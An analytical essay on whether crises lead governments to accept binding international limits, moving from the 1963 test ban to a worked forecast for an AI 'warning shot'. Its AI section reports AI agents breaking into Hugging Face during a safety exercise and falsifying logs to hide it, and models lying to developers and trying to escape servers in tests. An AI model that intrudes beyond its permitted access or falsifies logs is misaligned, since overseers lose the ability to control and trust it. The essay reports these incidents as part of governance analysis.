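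Experts can give coherent probabilities and still apply a double standard to evidence. In his 2005 book, Tetlock described asking specialists to judge imaginary discoveries in the Kremlin archives. They were more critical of the research when the discovery contradicted their own views. The same could easily happen with the missing Soviet records from the spring of 1963. If minutes turned up in which Khrushchev told his colleagues that he was accepting a partial ban because of China, a reader who believes the popular argument should ask whether she would have raised the same doubts about minutes that mentioned Cuba instead.

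## How much one case should change a forecast

If minutes turned up in Moscow proving that Khrushchev accepted a partial ban because of Cuba, they would settle whether the missile crisis caused this treaty. They wouldn't show whether crises usually lead governments to accept binding limits, which is what a forecaster needs to know. Similarly, a doctor can be certain that a drug cured one patient without knowing how many others it would cure.

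### Two questions and two updates

Take a reader who gives a probability of 0.2 to the view that serious shocks usually produce binding limits. This figure and the others in her calculations are illustrative. If the view is right, she thinks, a treaty had a 0.9 chance after October 1962. If the view is wrong, she has to ask how likely a treaty was for other reasons. The West had already drafted one and fallout was in the news, so she says 0.6. Bayes' rule then gives:

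0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.27

If she had given a treaty only a 0.1 chance of happening for other reasons, her belief would have risen to 0.69. The treaty is the same in both calculations, and only the strength of its other causes differs. The more likely those causes were to produce a treaty anyway, the weaker the lesson, even if the crisis helped. With the earlier estimate of a 0.38 chance of an atmospheric ban without the crisis, her belief would be 0.37.

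Suppose that on the optimistic view seven shocks in ten produce limits, and on the pessimistic view one in four does. A forecaster gives the optimistic view a probability of 0.2. If minutes from Moscow proved to her that the missile crisis produced the test ban, that probability would rise to 0.41. She would still think that shocks probably fail more often than they succeed, because the pessimistic view also allows for occasional successes.

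### A case that is famous for its outcome

These calculations assume she drew the test ban case at random from a list of crises, but people cite it because a treaty followed. Political scientists call choosing cases this way selection on the outcome, or on the dependent variable.

Scholars trying to explain fast economic growth often studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. All five had repressed labour, and many scholars concluded that this helps an economy grow. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, Geddes (1990) objected that studying only successes yields "only half the information needed", because slow-growing countries might repress labour just as much. She scored developing countries from 1 to 4 on repression and compared the scores with their growth between 1960 and 1982. In this wider sample the relationship disappeared. Repression accounted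 for about 7 per cent of the variation in growth, and more repression went with slightly slower growth. She didn't claim to have refuted the theory, since she controlled for nothing else.

A nuclear scare before a treaty could be a similar coincidence. Suppose there have been eight serious shocks and people remember any that led to limits. On the pessimistic view, each shock has a 0.25 chance of leading to limits, so the chance that at least one of the eight does is 1 − 0.75⁸, or 0.90. On the optimistic view, that chance is almost 1. If our reader hears that one shock led to limits, she should therefore raise her probability for the optimistic view only from 0.20 to 0.22, even if she is certain that the shock caused them.

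Studying only successes suits claims about necessary conditions, as Levy explains in *Case Studies*. To test the claim that states never accept limits without a shock, we should look at agreements and check whether a shock came first. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which banned military bases and nuclear explosions on the continent, is a counterexample. But people who hope that a future accident will bring a treaty are claiming that shocks are sufficient, or nearly so. Testing that claim requires us to look at shocks and see what followed.

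Selecting cases by their outcome can also make a real cause look weaker than it is. Collier and Mahoney (1996), in *Insights and Pitfalls*, give a hypothetical example in which the outcome rises by 0.77 for each unit of the cause across all cases, but by only 0.18 among those with high outcomes. A case with little of the cause has a high outcome only if something else raised it. If we compared only successful treaties, we might conclude that scares hardly matter because some treaties came without one, when those treaties may have had unusually favourable conditions instead.

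Collier and Mahoney say that tracing the steps from Cuba to Moscow doesn't remove this problem. Levy reports that many specialists in case studies disagree, because process tracing does not compare cases. The two positions are easier to reconcile if we separate the cause of this treaty from the usual effect of crises. Process tracing can show that the crisis caused this treaty, however we chose the case, but not how often crises have that effect.

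### Berlin, the 1973 alert and the 1983 war scare

Levy suggests we could learn a lot about the First World War by asking why the crises of the previous decade did not start a world war. Other nuclear crises between Washington and Moscow offer a similar comparison for the test ban. Because they involved the same two governments, many of the background conditions stay roughly constant.

In August 1961 East Germany began building the Berlin Wall, and in late October American and Soviet tanks faced each other at Checkpoint Charlie, a crossing point in the city. The United States and the Soviet Union had issued a joint statement of principles for disarmament talks in September, but it was not binding, and the Soviet Union had just resumed nuclear testing. The four powers with troops in Berlin reached a formal agreement on the city only in 1971, and it did not restrict weapons. But the test ban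 came 21 months after the tank standoff, so someone who counts any agreement reached within two years of a crisis could credit the treaty to Berlin too.

The 1973 alert is not a clear case of a crisis that failed to lead to arms control. On 24 October, during a war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, Brezhnev warned Nixon that he might send Soviet troops to the region alone. The United States put its forces worldwide, including nuclear forces, on higher alert. Just over eight months later, on 3 July 1974, the two leaders signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited underground tests above 150 kilotons. The same day, they signed a protocol that reduced the number of sites each side could defend against missiles from two to one.

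The gap between crisis and treaty was slightly shorter than in 1962–63, yet few people say that the alert produced these agreements. The usual explanation is that arms talks had been under way since 1969 and both leaders wanted results from their summit. That explanation is good, but test ban talks had also been under way for years before the Cuban crisis. The treaties did differ in what they achieved, since the threshold treaty did not enter into force until 1990.

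In November 1983 NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. Some Soviet forces went on higher alert, although historians disagree about how seriously Moscow feared an attack. Later that month the Soviet delegation walked out of talks on intermediate-range missiles because the first new American ones were arriving in Western Europe. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty eliminating such missiles in December 1987. Reagan later wrote that he had been surprised to learn how much Soviet leaders feared the United States, so the scare may have had a delayed effect. But Gorbachev had come to power in the meantime, and he is a much more obvious cause. The public also knew nothing about the scare at the time, so it could not add to the protests against the missiles.

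If we count Cuba as a success and the other three crises as failures, our reader's belief in the optimistic view falls from 0.2 to 0.04. If we also count 1973 as a success, it rises to 0.24 instead, so the result depends heavily on one debatable classification. Both calculations also wrongly assume that the four crises are a fair sample. Choosing three cases because no treaty promptly followed is also selection on the outcome. A fairer list would use a rule that ignores what happened afterwards, such as including every occasion when a superpower raised its nuclear alert level.

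### Reactors, ozone and a pandemic

Shocks outside superpower politics add more cases, but the agreements that followed them differ greatly in what they require.

| Shock | International response | Legal status | Limits on the dangerous activity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, March 1979 | Safety reviews by the IAEA, from 1982 | Voluntary | No |
| Ozone hole, reported in May 1985 | Montreal Protocol, September 1987 | Binding, in force from January 1989 | Yes |
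| Chernobyl, April 1986 | Conventions on early notification and on assistance, September 1986 | Binding, in force from October 1986 and February 1987 | No |
| Fukushima, March 2011 | IAEA action plan, September 2011 | Not binding | No |
| COVID-19, from early 2020 | Pandemic Agreement, adopted in May 2025 | Binding on its parties once in force, but not yet open for signature | No |

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania released little radiation, and other governments mostly treated it as an American problem to learn from. Chernobyl spread fallout across Europe, and workers at a Swedish power plant detected it before the Soviet government admitted the accident. Five months later, states adopted one convention that requires countries to warn others of an accident whose radiation could cross borders, and another that sets out how countries can request and give help.

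The Chernobyl conventions, the usual example of how fast a disaster can produce international law, created a duty to notify, which is a much smaller concession than a limit on activity. They let every country build and run whatever reactors it likes, and the last reactor at Chernobyl kept operating until December 2000. They are more like the 1963 hotline than the test ban, because they address the failure in communication that the accident exposed. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, adopted in 1994, eight years after the disaster, requires states to look after the safety of their plants and report to one another, but it gives no international body the power to close a plant.

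Fukushima was in the top severity category, like Chernobyl, yet it led only to an action plan. Switzerland later proposed a binding amendment on the safety of reactor design, but in February 2015 the parties to the safety convention adopted a non-binding declaration instead.

Governments agreed in December 2021 to negotiate a treaty on pandemics. The World Health Assembly adopted one on 20 May 2025, and the World Health Organization (WHO) describes it as legally binding. However, states can't sign or ratify it until they finish an annex on sharing samples of dangerous pathogens and the vaccines developed from them. Hindustan Times' *WHO's pandemic pact paralysed over pathogen sharing* describes a deadlock at the 2026 Assembly between richer countries, which wanted samples quickly, and developing countries, which wanted enforceable contracts that would give them a share of the resulting products.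 According to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), governments now aim to have the annex ready for May 2027, which is more than seven years after the COVID-19 outbreak began.

Only the ozone hole was followed fairly quickly by binding limits on the activity that caused the harm. The Montreal Protocol required most industrial countries to freeze and then halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. But scientists had warned about CFCs in 1974, and governments had signed a framework convention on the ozone layer in March 1985, two months before British researchers published their discovery of the hole. DuPont, the largest producer, came to support international limits in 1986 and could expect to sell substitutes. As with the test ban, the shock came when negotiations were already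 well advanced, so the other causes may have been enough to produce an agreement without it.

### Five proposed conditions

People who study these cases for lessons about AI have proposed five conditions that help a shock lead to an international agreement: a capable institution already exists, the cause is clear, the harm crosses borders, the main governments' interests are aligned, and a workable solution is available.

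The IAEA clearly saved time after Chernobyl, because it had the technical experts and the lawyers, and the Soviet Union was already a member. But the IAEA also existed when the Fukushima accident happened in 2011, and WHO existed when Covid-19 spread in 2020, so having an institution isn't enough to produce a quick agreement. The test ban suggests that a specialised institution isn't always necessary. Three governments settled the text in Moscow in ten days, after the Geneva committee had discussed the subject for more than a year.

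There is weaker evidence that knowing the cause of a crisis helps produce an agreement. The dispute over the origin of COVID-19 did damage relations between the United States and China. But the cause of the Fukushima accident was clear, and no treaty followed. Governments also signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had firmly linked the ozone hole to CFCs, although the general theory that CFCs damage ozone was already widely accepted.

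Chernobyl did cause harm across borders, unlike Three Mile Island. But the pandemic did far more harm in far more countries, and the pandemic agreement has taken much longer. In October 1962 the two sides shared a danger but almost no physical harm.

The best-supported condition is that a solution was available. The Western draft of August 1962 contained most of what became the test ban, and the ozone negotiators had been discussing controls for years. In the two years before Chernobyl, the IAEA had issued voluntary guidelines on reporting radioactive releases and on emergency assistance, which gave the drafters of the conventions that followed something to work from. But a draft achieves little by itself, since the Western partial proposals of 1959 to 1962 did not produce a treaty.

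We usually infer that governments' interests were aligned from the fact that they reached an agreement, so finding aligned interests in every successful case is weak evidence that they are essential. In the autumn of 1962, few observers could have predicted that Soviet and American interests in a partial ban would soon converge, and historians still dispute whether Cuba or China brought them together. Aligned interests can help a forecaster only if she can measure them before the outcome, for instance from what governments have already offered in negotiations.

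The five shocks in the table above are also too few to test all five conditions, which can combine in 32 ways if each is either present or absent. Levy notes that researchers can't test a theory on the same cases they used to build it. The list is therefore a useful checklist, but nobody has shown that it predicts which shocks will lead to agreements.

### Which past cases to count

To set a starting probability, a forecaster needs a reference class, the set of past cases she compares with the new one. None of the three reactor accidents produced prompt limits, and only one of the five shocks in the table did. One or two of the four nuclear crises did if she allows nine months for a treaty. If she allows thirty months, as she must to count the Montreal Protocol, the count rises to two or three, because the test ban then falls within the time allowed after Berlin as well as after Cuba. Her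 starting probability could range from 0 to 0.75, depending on the class and the time allowed, and each figure is very uncertain because there are so few cases.

Collier and Mahoney would have a forecaster first ask what the test ban is a case of. It could be a case of rivals stepping back from war, governments responding to pollution, or powerful states restricting a technology they already have. A broad class provides more cases but may mix events with different causes. They think it can be reasonable to choose a narrower set of similar cases, even if this introduces some selection bias. A sensible forecaster would try several classes and distrust any conclusion that holds for only one of them.

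She could instead reason from the mechanism and expect a similar shock to have a similar effect. That works only if the conditions that allowed the mechanism to operate are also present. Geddes describes an example from the sociologist Theda Skocpol's theory of revolutions. Skocpol argued that military threats from abroad led to revolution in France because its upper class was strong enough to block reform and its peasant villages were independent enough to rebel. Prussia and Japan faced threats at least as severe, but their upper classes could not obstruct the state and no revolution followed. Someone who generalized from France by considering only the military threat would have wrongly predicted revolutions in both countries.

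The conditions that supported the test ban were unusual. Each side could check the other's compliance without inspectors, and the weapons laboratories could keep testing underground. Only three governments had to agree, and their leaders could write to one another privately. If fear after Cuba did move Khrushchev and Kennedy towards a treaty, it did so under these conditions. A shock of the same size might achieve nothing where cheating is easy to hide or where the restricted activity has no acceptable substitute.

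### Eckstein's defence of the single case

The political scientist Harry Eckstein thought one case could teach much more than these warnings imply. In *Case Study and Theory in Political Science* (1975), he defended the study of crucial cases, which are unusually informative because of what a theory leads us to expect from them. Levy explains that if a theory holds in a case where we thought it would probably fail, our confidence in it should rise a great deal. He calls this the "Sinatra inference", after the song about New York in which anyone who can make it there can make it anywhere. Our confidence should fall a great deal if a theory fails where it should easily have succeeded. An expected success or failure should change our confidence only a little.

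Levy's example is Graham Allison's study of the missile crisis. If governments ever act like a single rational person, they should do so in an emergency that threatens national survival. Allison found that departmental routines and bargaining among officials shaped what happened even then, which is more surprising than the same finding would be about an ordinary budget.

The test ban was a fairly easy case, closer to the calculation that ended at 0.27, because by September 1962 the two sides disagreed mainly about a moratorium on underground tests. A defender of the popular argument can claim that it was a hard case. The two governments were bitter enemies, one of them was obsessively secretive, and their talks had failed for four years, so if a shock could produce limits there, it could do so almost anywhere. The reader who gave a treaty a 0.1 chance without the shock, and ended at 0.69,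 holds this view. Eckstein's logic is sound, so the disagreement is about how hard the case was.

Not everyone accepts Eckstein's method. *Paired Comparison and Theory Development* cites the political scientist Arend Lijphart's caution against accepting or rejecting a theory based on a single case. According to Rohlfing, Derek Beach and Rasmus Pedersen argue that the distinction between likely and unlikely cases makes no sense when the aim is to trace a mechanism. But anyone who uses the test ban to revise a forecast has to decide how surprising the treaty was, so some version of the distinction is hard to avoid.

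The comprehensive ban may be a better crucial case than the partial one. After October 1962, Kennedy and Khrushchev both said they wanted a comprehensive ban. If a severe fright makes governments accept limits that had seemed too great a sacrifice, they should have reached agreement that winter, but the talks failed. This damages the claim that shocks produce limits requiring large sacrifices, though shocks may still produce limits requiring small ones. A defender can answer that a comprehensive ban was never likely, because inspectors would have revealed Soviet military weakness and no scare could make that safe. Whether the failure was surprising depends on what we think Soviet leaders feared most.

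## Whether an AI incident would bring binding international limits

Some people who work on AI governance hope that a "warning shot", a frightening but survivable AI accident, would lead to international limits on AI, as the missile crisis supposedly led to the test ban. They note that AI has so far done less harm than many researchers fear it could. Governments are unlikely to restrict a valuable technology because of a forecast, but they might after a frightening accident. An accident is also one of the few things that could suddenly make many leaders fear a catastrophe, and Finke's argument for international agreements relies on that fear.

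### Doubts from people who want a ban

Some strong supporters of limits on AI doubt that an incident would bring them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want governments to stop companies from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. But in *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say that a clear warning may never come and that the world is not ready to use one.

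They mainly argue that any survivable disaster will come from a weaker system, because an AI able to overpower humanity would not make a clumsy mistake that people could survive and learn from. People may then draw the wrong lesson. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies could say that the real danger was the terrorist and that the world needed better AI to defend itself. If the terrorist had tricked a model into helping, the companies could say that a smarter model would have noticed.

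They also expect people to get used to warnings. By August 2025, AI systems had lied to their developers and tried to escape from servers in laboratory tests, though only some of the time and in contrived conditions. The world responded with "a collective shrug", and they expect later attempts to be treated as old news.

Some scientists think a laboratory leak may have started the COVID-19 pandemic, yet governments did not ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. This precedent for AI is weaker than it looks, because researchers still disagree about whether there was a leak. Governments might respond differently to an accident that everyone blamed on AI.

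Yudkowsky and Soares describe one way a minor accident could lead to a ban. Politicians who already wanted to ban superintelligence could use an accident with a much weaker system as their opportunity. American officials who already wanted to overthrow the Iraqi government used the attacks of 11 September 2001 in this way, although Iraq was largely unrelated to the attacks. But an AI treaty would need a rival's consent, which the United States did not need to invade Iraq.

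Other sceptics have listed the conditions a warning shot would have to meet. People would have to notice it, find it sudden and surprising, and blame AI for it. It would also have to happen early enough and turn people against further AI development, and a policy would have to be ready. The last two conditions are easy to overlook. A cyberattack, for instance, may instead lead governments to want more capable AI for defence.

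These seven conditions tend to go together. For example, an AI system that shut down a country's hospitals for a week would be noticeable, sudden and surprising. If each condition had a probability of 0.7, the chance of all seven holding would therefore be higher than the 8 per cent it would be if they were independent.

### The incidents of 2026 and the responses

In July 2026, nearly 700 AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents were taking part in a safety exercise and tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, which cites Reuters. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Anthropic, another AI laboratory, disclosed that its models had broken into outside organisations'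 systems during tests.

People did more than shrug this time, but few of the responses involved more than one country.

| Response | Who acted | Legal force | A binding limit between states? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses in training and testing | AI companies | None, each company chose its own | No |
| Inquiries | American authorities | Can lead to penalties or new rules | No |
| Laws on AI safety and incident reporting | American states and the European Union | Binding on companies | No |
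| White House accord, 29 September | President Trump and technology companies | Voluntary | No |
| Incident channel and dialogue, 25 September | United States and China | No published obligations | No |
| Understanding on military decisions, November | United States and China | No published text | No, though a binding version would be |

The channel and the dialogue came out of a summit in Washington between Donald Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Trump's preferred name for AI, and said the next meeting would take place by November. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) pointed out that nobody had said what kind of incident would justify using the channel.

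On 10 November, Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, officials had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

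Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. But in the same interview he described the agreement as covering "major" military operations (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Under that second description, a human could approve an operation and software could then make thousands of small decisions within it. More than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

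Xi's own remarks were more general. In *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), the Chinese state media outlet Global Times reports that he called for more coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to stay under human control. It is unclear whether officials held the separate round of talks promised by November. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the summit produced no major breakthrough.

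Other events that week made limits look less likely. On the day of the meeting, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (News, *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China*, 2026). Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. On 15 November, the United States and nine partner countries had signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technologies and supply chains (Asianet Newsable, *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*), a form of international cooperation on AI meant to secure the technology rather than limit it.

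The United States and China do not seem to have agreed to any binding limit on AI in response by late November 2026. The Council of Europe's convention on AI is a binding treaty, but it opened for signature in September 2024 and covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Four months without a treaty is weak evidence that none will come, since Khrushchev was still refusing a partial test ban four months after the missile crisis.

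### Which responses did the incidents cause?

The company pauses are the easiest to explain, because a company that has lost control of its agents has an immediate reason to stop running them. The incidents also gave authorities good reason to investigate, although an inquiry that becomes public after an incident may have started before it.

Much of the law on AI predates the July intrusion. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, and California passed a law in September 2025 that requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents. The intrusion can't have caused either law, though it may affect how strictly officials enforce them.

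American and Chinese officials had also discussed the risks of AI earlier, at talks in Geneva in May 2024. That November, President Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, so the Shenzhen understanding extends an older idea. In September 2026 Xi told Trump that the two sides could "continue" a dialogue on AI, according to the Chinese account summarised in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026).

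The best evidence that the incidents mattered is what Bessent said before the September summit. According to Arab 48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026), he listed uncontrolled behaviour by AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups among the risks the two governments had discussed. Uncontrolled agents had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier. But researchers had been warning about such agents for years, so he might have mentioned them anyway.

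The channel also doesn't address the failure that the Hugging Face intrusion exposed, for which the obvious remedy was better containment of agents inside the laboratories. American agents attacked an American company's platform, and nothing suggests that slow communication between Washington and Beijing made it worse. The Australian breach did cross a border, but it involved an American ally. The channel is for an incident that both governments can imagine but that has not yet happened. The events of July probably made the channel more urgent, but the two governments could plausibly have agreed to something similar without them.

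Fear of AI can also strengthen the case for competition. In the interview about the Shenzhen understanding, Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using. Yudkowsky and Soares predicted a similar response, in which governments treat more AI as the answer to harm from AI.

### Is a channel the first step towards limits?

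Some people have compared the incident channel to the Cold War "red telephone". The comparison is encouraging because the United States and the Soviet Union signed the hotline memorandum less than seven weeks before the test ban, and limits on AI could likewise soon follow a communication channel.

Although the hotline agreement was signed before the test ban, the Western draft of a partial ban was already ten months old by then. In 2026, Washington and Beijing have a channel but no known draft of a limit, and they have not begun to negotiate one.

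The hotline was also a simpler agreement because it needed no rule about which events to report. Each leader could decide when to send a message. The AI channel needs such a rule, as well as information that governments may not have. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their AI companies report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other, and would probably need technical staff to run the system.

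Experts have suggested different thresholds for an alert. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an agent that gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face intrusion might meet Triolo's test but not Chan's. A low threshold would produce many alerts, each of which could reveal how capable a country's systems were, while a high one would protect secrets but the alert might come too late to help. The AI channel is therefore more like the duty to notify that followed Chernobyl than the hotline.

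There is still a reasonable case for starting with a channel. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, suggest that it may be too early for arms control on AI because countries are still working out what they want from the technology. They point to confidence-building measures, a Cold War practice in which rivals reduce risk through openness and cooperation without agreeing to limits. The advice is sensible, but it doesn't show that limits will follow. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that the two countries' relationship allows.

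### Conditions in 1963 and now

| Condition | Test ban, 1963 | AI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A draft ready to sign | Yes, since August 1962 | None known between the two governments |
| Number of parties | Three | Two leading powers, with developers in other countries |
| Detection without inspection | Yes, for explosions in the three environments | Possible for large data centres, but not for what the computers in them do |
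| Cost to the signatories | Fairly low, because underground tests continued | High for a limit on advanced AI, lower for a narrow military rule |
| Attribution of the shock | Clear, from photographs of the missiles | Clear in some cyber incidents, hard in a pandemic |
| Who builds the technology | Governments | Mostly private companies |

Detection is probably the biggest difference. Rivals could detect atmospheric tests from abroad, but nobody has a comparable way to find out from outside what an AI system can do. Fujimoto and Benz say that even with direct access to a system, there is no generally accepted method for detecting harmful behaviour in advance. A government that signed a limit on dangerous capabilities would therefore have no good way to tell whether its rival was complying.

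Fujimoto and Benz also describe three differences between AI and nuclear weapons that Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison identified in 2023. Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments built nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons need large physical facilities, but AI is digital. AI also improves so quickly that an agreement could be out of date before negotiators finish it. Kennedy's negotiators did not have this problem, because what counted as an atmospheric explosion would be the same ten years later.

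Another reason for pessimism is that a limit on the most capable AI systems would restrict exactly what the United States and China are competing over. So far nobody has found an equivalent of underground testing that would satisfy both. Conditions for arms control in general are also poor. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026.

Yet some conditions are better now than in 1963. The United States and China lead in AI, so two governments could do a great deal by themselves, while the test ban needed three. Trump and Xi are also in closer contact than Kennedy and Khrushchev, who met only once, in Vienna in 1961. Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 and expected to meet again in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. But that contact depends heavily on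 the two men. Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem as long as both were in charge.

The physical needs of AI might also make verification easier than Kissinger and Allison's contrast suggests. Training the most advanced models takes huge numbers of specialised chips in data centres that use as much electricity as a city. Satellites can detect these buildings, and American export rules show that a government can try to control who gets the chips, and even who rents time on them. But it is much harder to tell whether a data centre is training a forbidden system or serving ordinary customers. If a limit relied on chip controls, China would also have to accept a tool that Washington has been using against it.

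Verification methods can also improve once governments want them. The American-Soviet treaty that eliminated intermediate-range missiles in the 1980s banned one Soviet missile but allowed another that looked the same from outside. As Fujimoto and Benz explain, experts developed a radiation detector that could tell the two apart by the neutrons from their warheads. But the inspectors knew what physical difference to measure, and researchers would first have to find an equivalent for AI.

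Private ownership may help in some ways too. In the test ban, Kennedy and Khrushchev restricted their own armed forces. A government that limits AI companies gives up less of its own power, and may find it easier to admit a company's accident than a military one. Companies can also have reasons to welcome a rule that binds their competitors, as DuPont did with limits on CFCs. But a company holds the records of what its agents did, and it may prefer to keep an accident quiet.

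AI's role in an incident could be easy or hard to prove. The company that runs an agent may be able to identify it beyond doubt from its logs, which is better evidence than investigators get after most disasters. But if a terrorist used AI to design a virus, the virus might carry no sign of it, and he could have spread his questions across several models and accounts.

The best prospect is probably a narrow rule that keeps humans in charge of major military operations. In 2024 experiments that Fujimoto and Benz describe, researchers had five AI models play national leaders, and all five tended to escalate conflicts. A few runs ended in violent or even nuclear action. Neither side should want such a system to start a war by itself, so both would give up fairly little by agreeing to the rule. They may have to give up more if decisions made at machine speed start to win battles. Each side would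 also struggle to check whether a human on the other side had really made a decision or had only approved the AI's choice.

### A worked forecast

Suppose an AI agent escapes a company's control and shuts down hospitals in several countries, including the United States and China, for a week. The likelihood that the two governments would then reach an agreement depends on what counts as an agreement, so the forecast needs three definitions.

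- A working channel has named offices on both sides and an agreed threshold for sending an alert.
- A notification duty is a legal obligation to tell the other government about serious incidents.
- A binding limit is a legal obligation that restricts the development or use of the most capable AI systems.

All the figures below are illustrative. The first two are for the incident's severity and attribution, and the yearly chances depend partly on how ready a treaty text is.

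| Input | Working channel | Notification duty | Binding limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the incident alarms both governments enough | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Chance that both then accept that AI caused it | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Yearly chance of agreement if both conditions hold | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Yearly chance of agreement otherwise | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.02 |

The severity figure is lower for the binding limit because governments would need a worse scare to give up more. The yearly chances are high for the channel because Trump and Xi have already approved one in principle. They are low for the limit because it has no text and no agreed method of verification, and the American president opposes international regulation.

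The chance that both conditions hold for a binding limit is 0.3 × 0.8, or 0.24. The chance of such a limit within two years of the incident is therefore:

0.24 × (1 − 0.9²) + 0.76 × (1 − 0.98²) = 0.08

The same calculation gives the other results.

| Agreement | Two years, with the incident | Two years, without it | Five years, with the incident | Five years, without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working channel | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
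| Notification duty | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| Binding limit | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.10 |

The incident adds 17 percentage points to the chance of a working channel within two years, but only 5 within five years. It mainly speeds up the channel, which the governments would probably have set up anyway. The incident roughly doubles the chance of a binding limit within two years, but that chance remains small. If a limit did follow within two years, there would be only about a 50% chance that the incident was necessary for it, assuming the incident never prevents an agreement.

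Changing the inputs for the binding limit shows which of them matter most.

| Change to the inputs | Chance of a binding limit |
|---|---|
| None, two years | 0.08 |
| Attribution falls from 0.8 to 0.4 | 0.06 |
| Severity rises from 0.3 to 0.8 | 0.14 |
| A text is ready, so the yearly chance after a successful shock is 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Five years allowed instead of two | 0.17 |
| High severity, a text ready and five years | 0.57 |

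Having a treaty text ready raises the chance of a binding limit within two years about as much as a far more severe incident does, and it is the only one of these factors that diplomats can work on in advance. With all three favourable changes, a limit becomes more likely than not. People who expect a warning shot to lead to a limit may be assuming all three, while sceptics are assuming the conditions in the first row.

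Of the five earlier shocks outside superpower politics, from reactor accidents to the pandemic, one led to binding limits within about thirty months. That suggests a starting probability of 0.2, well above 0.08. But the one success was the ozone hole, where negotiations were already far advanced, so it is better to compare the 0.2 with the row where a text is ready, which has a similar figure of 0.15.

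Two of the model's assumptions overstate how much an incident would help. It holds the incident's effect constant for as long as five years. If the fear lasts only one year, the five-year chance of a limit falls from 0.17 to 0.11, barely more than the 0.10 without an incident. The model also assumes that an incident cannot make an agreement less likely. If each government blamed the other for the attack on the hospitals, they might break off talks, as the test ban negotiators nearly did after the U-2 affair.

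The forecast also covers only limits on the most capable systems. A legally binding version of the Shenzhen understanding would also be a limit, and it would require states to give up less. If the yearly chance of such a treaty was 0.2 after a successful shock and 0.05 otherwise, with the assumptions about severity and attribution unchanged, the chance of getting one within two years would be 0.16. That treaty would more likely follow a different kind of incident, such as a military system firing without orders, and armies are more likely than companies to keep such an accident secret.
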